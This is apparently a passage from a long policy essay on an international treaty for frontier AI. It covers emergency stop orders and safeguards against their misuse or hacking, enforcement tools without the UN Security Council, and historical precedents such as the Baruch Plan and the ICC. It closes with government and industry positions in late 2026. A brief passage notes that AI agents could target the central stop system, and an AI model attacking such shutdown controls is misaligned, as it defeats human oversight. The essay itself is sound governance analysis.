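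Duty officers might also be tempted to misuse stop orders. The American government might fear that a Chinese officer would suspend an American model just before an important launch, and China would fear the same of an American officer. Requiring two officers of different nationalities to agree would prevent this, but would give each of them a small veto. A better arrangement would let either officer order a stop for one hour and require both to agree to extend it to the full 72 hours. The officers would have to cite evidence from the system's records or from a victim, and a judge at the treaty's tribunal could cancel the order at any time. If the order proved baseless, the treaty organisation would compensate the company.

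Even with these safeguards, a determined bloc of 13 members could extend a suspension for political reasons, but doing so would be slower, more public and more expensive, and the company could still appeal. That would probably not satisfy Washington or Beijing, but both have some interest in a channel for urgent warnings, as their own narrow deal on AI incidents suggests.

The third danger is that a system able to stop every frontier model would be an obvious target for hackers and AI agents. It could also fail by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world. A false order to stop, sent to every AI company at once, could do comparable damage if hospitals, banks and power companies had come to rely on their models.

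For this reason the duty officer should have no master switch. The officer would send a signed order to a particular operator, whose staff would check the signature and carry out the order with their own controls. An order to several operators at once would need more signatures. The central system could never start a model, change it or read its weights. If an attacker took the duty office offline, the automatic measures at each company would keep working. Checking the signature would take up some of the 60 seconds, so the treaty's time limit would have to allow for that delay.

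## Enforcing a decision without the Security Council

An order to stop an AI system works only if the operator obeys it. If the operator's government tells it to carry on, the council can vote that the government has broken the treaty, but that vote will not stop the system. Only the Security Council can oblige every UN member to punish a breach, and any of its five permanent members can veto that decision.

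The nuclear agency, the IAEA, has always had this problem. When its board finds a breach by majority vote, it must report the breach to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the agency's statute, the board can also cut off the agency's own aid, and two thirds of the members voting can suspend a persistent violator's rights, but only the Security Council can impose compulsory sanctions.

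### How Iran's case reached the Council

On 24 September 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance, more than two years after the agency's director had reported the country's secret nuclear work. The board did not immediately report Iran to the Council. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) describes the delay as another chance for Iran to choose diplomacy. The Western governments also needed time to win over Russia and China, which had abstained. According to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, Russia and China agreed on 30 January 2006 to support a report if the Council did not act until after the board's March meeting. The board voted 27 to 3 for the report on 4 February. Iran responded by ending the extra inspections it had accepted voluntarily, and eight days later the agency removed many of its cameras and seals.

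According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, the Council issued a non-binding statement in March 2006 and in July demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium by the end of August. It imposed its first sanctions on 23 December 2006, 15 months after the board's finding, and three more rounds by June 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that Iran still did not comply with most of the resolutions' provisions. After the sanctions began, Iran first agreed to limits in an interim deal in November 2013, which led to the 2015 deal. American and European measures against its oil and banks in 2012, which needed no Council vote, had roughly halved its oil exports by 2013 and probably did more than the Council's sanctions to persuade Iran to negotiate.

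A Security Council decision is slow even when no permanent member vetoes it, and the target may ignore it for years. An AI body would therefore lose less by doing without the Council than a reader of the Charter would expect.

*Exposing nuclear non-compliance* proposes that the Security Council adopt a standing resolution in advance. Any state that the nuclear agency later found in breach would then have to suspend its most sensitive nuclear work, without a further vote by the Council. A permanent member could veto the resolution itself but, once it was adopted, could not block its use against an ally. The Council has never adopted such a resolution.

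The nuclear rules also offer a useful standard of proof. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that the board can report a state when inspectors cannot verify that it has not diverted material to weapons, even if they have not found a bomb. An AI treaty could likewise treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach, without requiring proof of what the hidden model was doing.

### Tools that need no Council vote

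| Tool | Who acts | How fast | Cost to those who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the finding | The inspectorate | Days | Worse relations with the accused state |
| Suspending membership rights | The treaty's members | Months or years | The state may walk out |
| Listing the state as high-risk | A group of regulators | A year or more | Little |
| Refusing market access | Regulators in large markets | Weeks, once the law exists | Users lose the service |
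| Withholding chips or chip-making machines | The few supplier countries | Days to order, years to take full effect | Lost sales and retaliation |
| Restricting trade with non-members | Members' customs services | A year or more | Lost trade |
| Suing or prosecuting | Victims and prosecutors | Years | Legal costs |

*IAEA safeguards sanctions*, by Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, points out that publishing a finding takes little effort and alerts every government that it may need to react. But other governments have to believe the finding. RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* warns that many countries suspect that Western reports on North Korean smuggling are propaganda, although they trusted the UN panel. This is another reason to include inspectors from different countries on each team.

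Suspension hurts only a state that values its membership. Members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended Syria's rights in April 2021, but Wasil and colleagues judged three years later that the case was still largely unresolved. North Korea left the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in June 1994, three days after the agency's board stopped all non-medical aid to it on 10 June. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) adds that North Korea then claimed it no longer had to let inspectors work, although the agency held that its inspection agreement with the country was still in force.

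The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts pressure on governments through banks, although it has no power to fine anyone. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weak rules and a "black list" of those with the highest risk. Banks then check customers from these countries more closely, or avoid them. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output.

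A listing has even worked on a permanent member of the Security Council. The task force listed Russia in 2000, and Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001 and was removed from the list in 2002. But at the time Russia wanted Western investment and was not yet a member of the task force. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the task force suspended its membership but did not list it, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. An AI version should decide by majority. It would also need companies to fill the role of the banks, perhaps insurers and cloud companies that charge more or refuse service when a country is listed.

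### Markets and chips

The European Union has the strongest market-access law for AI. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros. The law applies to any provider anywhere whose models reach users in the EU, which has about 450 million people and between a sixth and a fifth of the world's economic output. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) objects that the law burdens American firms in particular and could help China catch up.

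The Commission does not yet have the staff to match these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The Commission's first step was to send information requests to more than 30 companies around the start of September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September. But a regulator can move quickly when it wants to. Italy's privacy authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country at the end of March 2023. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an opt-out from training and an age check.

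Whether exclusion works depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose the company earns a fifth of a model's revenue in the EU. Obeying a worldwide 30-day halt would cost it about a twelfth of the model's annual revenue. Exclusion from the EU would cost as much in five months, so the threat of a longer exclusion gives the company a reason to obey. But if the halt had no end date, the company would lose all the model's revenue by obeying and only a fifth by refusing. To enforce a permanent ban, the members would have to exclude the company's other products as well.

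Chips give a few governments more power than any market does, because the supply depends on Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML. Nvidia's designs account for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Demand exceeds supply, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that this increases American leverage. The shortage also reduces the revenue lost when a sale is blocked, because Nvidia can soon sell the chip to another buyer.

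The American controls on China are the main test of this tool. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. So the controls have kept China short of chips, but smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total compute, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

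The controls also change with American policy. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that these sales could reach one million chips. On 16 November 2026 his administration restricted exports to overseas data centres that Chinese companies use, with new licence requirements for companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). A treaty council could not rely on controls that one government loosens and tightens for its own reasons.

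### Trade limits and lawsuits

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals made it expensive to stay outside. From 1990 its members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. Countries joined partly because of the trade limits and partly because a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

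The protocol's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell such goods from others. Trager and colleagues' proposal to ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries would face the same problem. Limits on chips and cloud services would be easier to apply. But the ozone measures worked because most of the large producers had joined. If the United States stayed outside an AI treaty, members applying these limits would cut themselves off from most of the world's AI compute.

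Lawsuits and prosecutions don't require a treaty. Aguirre wants executives to face criminal charges if their companies' systems cause significant harm. The Volkswagen scandal shows that national courts can punish a foreign company. American regulators accused the German carmaker of cheating on emissions tests in September 2015, and by March 2017 it had pleaded guilty and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It paid because it had factories and customers in the United States. One of its managers went to prison after police arrested him in Florida, but its former chief executive stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Liability can therefore deter a company with assets abroad, but it does little about harm that nobody can pay for afterwards.

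### A small state that hosts a banned system

Suppose a country of five million people hosts a data centre with 20,000 imported chips, where a foreign company runs a model the council has banned. The council publishes its finding within days. Chip suppliers stop deliveries, cloud companies and banks cut off the operator, and the company's home government threatens to prosecute. A government that only wanted the tax revenue would probably give in within weeks.

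If it held out, the chips would keep running. If a tenth of them failed each year and the operator could not replace any, about 16,000 would still work after two years. Blocking the service abroad would end most of its income sooner, but would not stop a government that wanted the model for its own use. Iran and North Korea endured far harsher measures. A powerful ally could also supply replacement chips, much as Russia protected Syria. These tools can help make governments honour stop orders but cannot replace those orders, because even in the easier case they take far too long to stop an agent that does its damage in minutes.

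### A leading power that ignores a ruling

If the United States ignored a ruling, the members' best tool would be access to their markets. American companies want European customers, and some might accept tests against Washington's wishes to keep them. Cutting off chip supplies would be of little use. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying American companies, but Taiwan depends on American weapons, ASML's machines contain American parts, and the United States already has most of the compute.

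Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they have less foreign revenue to lose. China is more vulnerable over chips. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But the United States already withholds the best chips for its own reasons, so China would gain nothing by obeying the council unless Washington agreed to sell it more chips in return.

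A market ban would not stop either country from using a model inside a laboratory or an army. A company in either country could stop selling the model abroad and use it at home to build the next one.

### Legal and political objections

Members of the WTO may not normally treat one member's goods or services worse than another's, so excluding a model because its home country had not joined the AI treaty would invite a complaint. The WTO allows exceptions to protect life and security, but its tribunals check for unfair discrimination. In 1998 the United States lost a case over its ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, mainly because it had treated exporting countries unequally. It won in 2001, after making the rules more flexible and trying to negotiate a treaty. An AI rule would be more likely to survive a complaint if it applied the same test to every company.

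International law also limits retaliation for a broken treaty. A state injured by the breach may suspend some of its obligations to the offender, but its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission left open whether other states may join in. The drafters could avoid most of this dispute by writing the penalties into the treaty, so that each member accepts them when it joins. Refusing to sell chips usually needs less justification, because states rarely have a duty to sell them.

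A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined. Defenders of trade limits reply that members are only controlling what crosses their own borders. The Montreal Protocol also exempted non-members that met its limits. An AI treaty could copy this by admitting any model that its inspectors had tested, so an American company could comply even if the United States did not join.

The political objections, such as the risk of retaliation, are harder to answer. According to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), US officials prepared for a Chinese response when they tightened chip rules in November. China's limits on rare earth exports in 2025 had already forced some carmakers to halt production. Members could act on the same day and share the losses, so that the offender could not single out the weakest of them. That would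 help against a mid-sized country, but probably not enough against the United States or China.

Enforcers also tend to choose weak targets. Carlson lists the six states that the nuclear agency had reported by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None was a permanent member of the Security Council, partly because the nuclear treaty does not require those five to open all their nuclear material to inspection. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) records Iran's complaint that the Council was punishing a member of the treaty while Israel remained outside it. Automatic triggers and published reasons would make such favouritism harder, but the members would still find it easier to punish a small country.

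Against a great power, members can realistically enforce conditions on what its companies do in the members' territory. They can require tests of models sold there and reports of incidents that affect their networks, and their courts can award damages against companies whose assets they can reach. The supplier countries can also slow China's purchases of foreign chips. Members need the consent of the government concerned to inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, halt a model in internal use, cap training or set any rule for the armed forces.

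## What great powers accepted and refused in earlier negotiations

An AI body can inspect American and Chinese laboratories only if the United States and China accept its terms. But a powerful state has most reason to refuse inspectors whom no government can dismiss and decisions that no government can block, so it may be less willing to join as the review becomes more independent. Designers may therefore have to choose between a strict body without the leading AI powers and a weak one that includes them.

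### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

Political scientists call this the trade-off between depth and participation. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Other scholars had found that states obey most treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. Downs and his co-authors compared this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces. In their model of two countries that cut tariffs, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

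They suggested that a group might achieve more by admitting only states that would rarely need to cheat. In 1996 they said they did not know whether states had to choose between a deep treaty and a broad one. By 1998 they were more confident that groups that start small tend to reach deeper agreements.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces that conclusion to the assumption that every member must follow the same policy. Suppose eleven countries are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that would allow the most. If all eleven vote on a common limit, the sixth country's preference wins. If only the five strictest join, the third country's preference wins, so the smaller group gets a tighter limit. But if a treaty can set a different limit for each member, a reluctant country can join on easier terms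 without loosening anyone else's. The Montreal Protocol set different limits for different members, and its original members accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals.

An AI treaty could use the same method for duties. It might require European members to license every frontier model but, at first, require only incident reports from the United States. The method is harder to apply to the veto, because a member that can block a council's decisions can block them for everyone. The nearest equivalent would be to exempt a reluctant member from certain decisions, which would protect that member but leave the council free to act on the other members.

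Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental agreements in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Agreements with specific obligations attracted fewer members, while monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes attracted more members. This is encouraging for an inspectorate, since governments seem to mind precise limits more than checks. However, a count of ratifications gives Malta the same weight as the United States, and for AI two countries matter far more than the rest. The sample also leaves out treaties that failed in negotiation, some perhaps because a great power refused to be inspected.

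The trade-off may also weaken over time. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that it is present when a large group of states makes its first trade agreement, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put nuclear energy under an international authority and to abolish the veto over punishing violators. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other experts had drafted a first version of the plan that March without the veto clause. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch added the clause.

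In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that the authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said, partly because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, which he thought left too little time for a long debate.

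The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). They would have six months to pass laws punishing violators. The Security Council would keep its role, and its permanent members would keep their veto. In July he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Atomic Energy Control*.

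The Soviet position on inspection then softened. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that on 30 December Gromyko accepted that these bodies should be able to decide "by majority in appropriate cases". He still refused to give up the veto over sanctions. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that he regarded the clause ending that veto as a revision of the Charter.

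That day the commission adopted a report containing the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the plan, and the plan stalled there. The General Assembly endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, according to a chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, but could not impose it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

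Historians disagree about how much the veto clause mattered. *International Control*, the US Department of Energy's account on OSTI, stresses that the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender its veto, but adds that the official Soviet objection was the lack of a ban on the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts more weight on the American monopoly, which Stalin would not let a treaty prolong, and on Truman's and Baruch's refusal to compromise. David Holloway, who used documents from Stalin's files for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

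Some Americans argued at the time that Baruch was wrong to focus on the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, and a UN veto would not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, largely agree. They conclude that the plan had several flaws, each enough to make it fail. They also identify a hidden American veto in its timetable, which began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. The United States could have learned what it wanted from the survey and then withdrawn, having given up very little.

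The American monopoly on the bomb seems a better explanation than the veto clause. Without that clause, Stalin would still have had to admit foreign inspectors while only his rival had the bomb. In December, Gromyko conceded that Moscow could accept majority decisions on inspection, but not on punishment. That distinction is still useful to a designer, though the concession may have been insincere, since both governments were by then negotiating largely for propaganda.

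The United States also expected to lose little by giving up the veto, as Baruch offered, because in 1946 it could count on a majority in almost any UN vote. It no longer can, as the General Assembly committee's vote on AI showed. But the timetable problem is much the same. If a treaty began by counting China's chips while American companies kept their lead, China would see it much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's survey.

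### The International Criminal Court

Fifty years later, governments argued over whether the Security Council should control the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In 1994 the UN's International Law Commission wrote a draft under which the court would have needed the Council's permission to prosecute anyone over a situation the Council was already handling. Any permanent member could have protected itself or an ally by vetoing the permission. The United States wanted the Council to have that control.

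In 1997 Singapore proposed reversing the rule so that the International Criminal Court could proceed unless the Security Council asked it to wait. Britain accepted the proposal that December, which split the permanent members. Under Article 16 of the court's statute, the Council can delay a case for twelve months at a time, but only by passing a resolution. A permanent member that wants to stop a case therefore needs at least eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

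At the final conference in Rome, the United States also asked that the court need a non-member country's consent to try that country's citizens, even for crimes committed in a member's territory. The conference declined to consider this proposal by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. On 17 July 1998 it adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against the statute, while Russia, France and Britain voted for it.

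The United States, China and Russia, the three largest military powers, are not members of the International Criminal Court. China never signed its statute. Russia signed in 2000 and withdrew its signature in 2016, just after the court's prosecutor described the situation in Crimea as an occupation. After the court issued a warrant for President Putin in March 2023, Russia put the prosecutor and several judges on its wanted list. All three governments have still been willing to see the court used against others. They let the Security Council refer Darfur to it in 2005 and voted to refer Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed the referral of Syria in 2014.

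The United States signed the Rome Statute in December 2000 and renounced its signature in May 2002. The next month it vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia to make the Security Council use Article 16 to protect peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the Court. The Council gave these peacekeepers a year's immunity and renewed it once. In 2004 Washington dropped its request for another renewal because it lacked the votes. The reversed rule, under which the Council must vote to block a case rather than to allow it, therefore worked as Singapore had intended.

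American governments have also put pressure on the court's staff. In 2020 the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and a colleague over an investigation in Afghanistan, and President Biden lifted them in 2021. President Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, after the court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister. By December 2025 the sanctions covered at least eight judges and three prosecutors. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, has said that American companies closed his accounts. An AI inspectorate would be more exposed to such measures, because it would probably rely on American chips, cloud services and software.

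The International Criminal Court has survived and has about 125 members, and a few leaders now plan their travel around its warrants. But it has never tried a citizen of a permanent member of the Security Council, and some smaller states are leaving. Hungary gave notice in 2025 while it was hosting Israel's prime minister, and the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their withdrawal that September.

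The dispute over non-members is the part of this history most relevant to an AI body. A rule that members may test any model sold in their territory resembles the court's claim to try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States accepts that foreign regulators can fine its companies, so it might tolerate the tests. It would be much less likely to tolerate an international official's order to shut down a model running in California.

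### Landmines and nuclear weapons

The Mine Ban Treaty has no special terms for the great powers. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, a nine-year delay and permission to keep some systems that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The other governments refused. The conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not block the text, and it did not sign the treaty.

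The treaty still changed a good deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, open trade in them has almost ended, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Even the United States hardly used such mines after 1991. But Russia has laid huge numbers of them in the war in Ukraine, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine in late 2024.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow. These governments had accepted the ban for years while Russia stayed outside it, but they changed their minds when Russia became an immediate threat. An AI coalition could break up in the same way if its members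 came to believe that a hostile outsider was gaining a decisive lead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 attracted the great powers by giving them a privileged status. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, the same five that have a veto in the Security Council today, could keep their weapons. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. France and China joined only in 1992. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the bargain became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from preventing others from getting nuclear weapons.

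In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, though American security guarantees probably deserve much of the credit for keeping the number that low. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea, the only country to have left, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to withdraw too.

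The five have been slower to meet their own obligations. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, mainly because of separate deals between Washington and Moscow. The last of those deals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

This bargain would be a poor fit for frontier AI. In 1968 the main worry was that more countries would get nuclear weapons, so a treaty that exempted the five nuclear powers could still deal with most of the problem. Today the most capable systems are in the United States and China, the two countries that would ask for the exemption. The draft agreement that gives them both a veto is less lopsided, because it would also limit their training runs.

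### When great powers accept inspection

| Agreement | Special terms for great powers | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | They may keep nuclear weapons | Member | Member | Member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Council seats favour large chemical industries, but nobody has a veto | Member | Member | Member |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | None | Never signed | Never signed | Never signed |
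| International Criminal Court, 1998 | The Security Council can delay a case | Signed, then renounced | Signed, then withdrew | Never signed |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that great powers will sometimes join a strict body without a veto. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to it, and its inspectors visit their factories. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already promised each other in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which their generals no longer valued much. Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, so the convention was less deep for these two powers than its inspection rules suggest.

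The great powers had renounced biological weapons too, but in 2001, after six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues attribute an American refusal of verification to concern about proprietary information. Frontier AI companies, like biotechnology companies, have valuable secrets, and frontier AI also has military value that no government has decided to give up. The chemical precedent would become more relevant if the leading powers concluded that some kinds of AI were too dangerous to use themselves.

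### A strict body with few members or a weak one with many

Suppose a strict body covers 10 per cent of frontier AI and removes 90 per cent of the risk from the systems it covers. A weak body covers 95 per cent and removes 20 per cent of the risk from those systems. If risk is spread evenly across frontier AI, the totals are:

- Strict body: 0.10 × 0.90 = 9 per cent of all risk
- Weak body: 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 per cent of all risk

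The strict body would have to cover about 21 per cent of frontier AI (0.19 ÷ 0.90) to match the weak one. The weak body would do better than the strict one as long as it removed more than about 9.5 per cent of the risk it covered.

The first figure has some basis in data, since the UN panel's figures place 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers outside the United States and China. If China, with 15 per cent, joined the strict body and the United States did not, coverage would rise to 25 per cent and the reduction to 22.5 per cent, slightly more than the weak body achieves. On these assumptions, even if every other country joined, the strict body would do better than the weak one only if it also included China or the United States.

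The sum leaves out a lot, including two points against the strict body. Risk is probably not spread evenly, because a single reckless laboratory outside the treaty could cause a disaster however well the members behave. Companies might also move their riskiest work to countries that had not joined. In the body's favour, it could test American models sold in its members' markets, which would extend its coverage well beyond the computers on their territory.

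The sum also leaves out time. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models broad, shallow agreements, which are short-lived, and narrow, deep ones, which last longer, and finds that the broad ones still leave countries better off. That model deals with problems such as climate change, where every tonne of emissions avoided helps. It may be a poor guide to AI if the main danger is one catastrophic failure. A weak body could also become stricter over time, as nuclear inspections did, or it could delay anything better because governments believed the problem was already being dealt with.

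## Where governments stand in late 2026 and what could be agreed

The United States refused twice in two days to accept a global authority over AI. On 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" and told the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," Xinhua reported. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Most other governments were at least willing to discuss the subject. AI came up in 128 of that session's 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to a count cited by the Center on International Cooperation.

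The United States held this position before those two speeches. When the General Assembly considered a resolution on military AI in 2025, the American delegation warned against a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

But it leaves some room for talks. Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was objecting only to where the talks might lead. Trump promised to watch the technology closely, and his government made a deal with China on AI incidents that autumn. Washington seems willing to join exchanges it can leave at any time, but not anything in which other countries could outvote it.

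### What China wants from the UN

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, answered Kratsios at the same Council meeting. He said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and he warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and major powers seeking "digital hegemony". He named nobody but was clearly referring to the American export controls and the alliances behind them. As a remedy he proposed open-source models, which Chinese companies publish and their American rivals mostly do not.

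China has said since 2023, when it released Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, that it supports discussing an international institution for AI within the UN. The initiative also asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that keep others from developing AI. In October 2026 China added a "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for more open-source cooperation and a bigger voice for developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026).

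Used this way, "UN-centred" governance means that all governments discuss the rules as equals and that poorer countries get access to the technology. It does not obviously mean that foreign inspectors may enter Chinese laboratories. China does accept checking models before release, and since August 2023 its rules have required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But it has not offered to let anyone else do the checking, and a body that licensed open models would restrict what Fu was recommending.

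The United States and China would probably both resist a strong inspectorate, but for different reasons and with different room to bargain. China could join a UN body early and then try to keep it weak from inside, while the United States would be more likely to stay out.

### France, Britain, Brazil and Russia

Of the five permanent members, France has asked for the most. It called the Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by China's state news agency (尚 and 谭, 2026). President Macron wants every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. He also told the Assembly that France intends to compete to build frontier AI. France might therefore support inspections more readily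 than a cap on training.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the company heads were right that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to look for a single set of global safety standards, but he did not propose a new organisation.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was angrier, accusing a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. He said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission. The companies Brazil would be regulating are mostly foreign. Many governments in the global South are in the same position, which is why they could form a majority for strict rules and why the US government distrusts that majority.

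Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls. The deputy ambassador also said that international dialogue should take place between governments and rest on consensus, 尚 and 谭 report. Under a consensus rule, Russia could block any text, so its position would in effect keep the veto.

Agreement on the substance does not always help either. According to United Nations records, one of the Assembly's committees approved a text in 2025 demanding human control over AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against it. The three Western governments had declared in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they were apparently willing to follow the rule but did not want the Assembly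 to impose it on them.

### What the company heads asked for

Dario Amodei told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, and Sam Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked for an agreement on biological weapons, methods of verification and testing standards. Both men also wanted governments to keep any single company or country from holding the power of AI. National law can't easily do this, because the American government has little reason to prevent an American lead.

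According to AsiaOne, neither of them asked for an authority that could license a model, enter a laboratory without an invitation or order a company to stop. They also did not discuss how such an authority would vote. A cynic would say that a company risks nothing by asking for rules that the Council cannot pass. They may also have avoided the subject because the American government, on which they depend for licences and contracts, had already ruled it out.

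The companies' White House accord to "self-police" is weaker still, since it creates no legal duty. Such texts also do little to bind a government. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, who followed them in October with an executive order that required some developers to report their test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. These promises may prepare companies for a law, but until Congress passes one, they last only as long as the president and the companies want them to.

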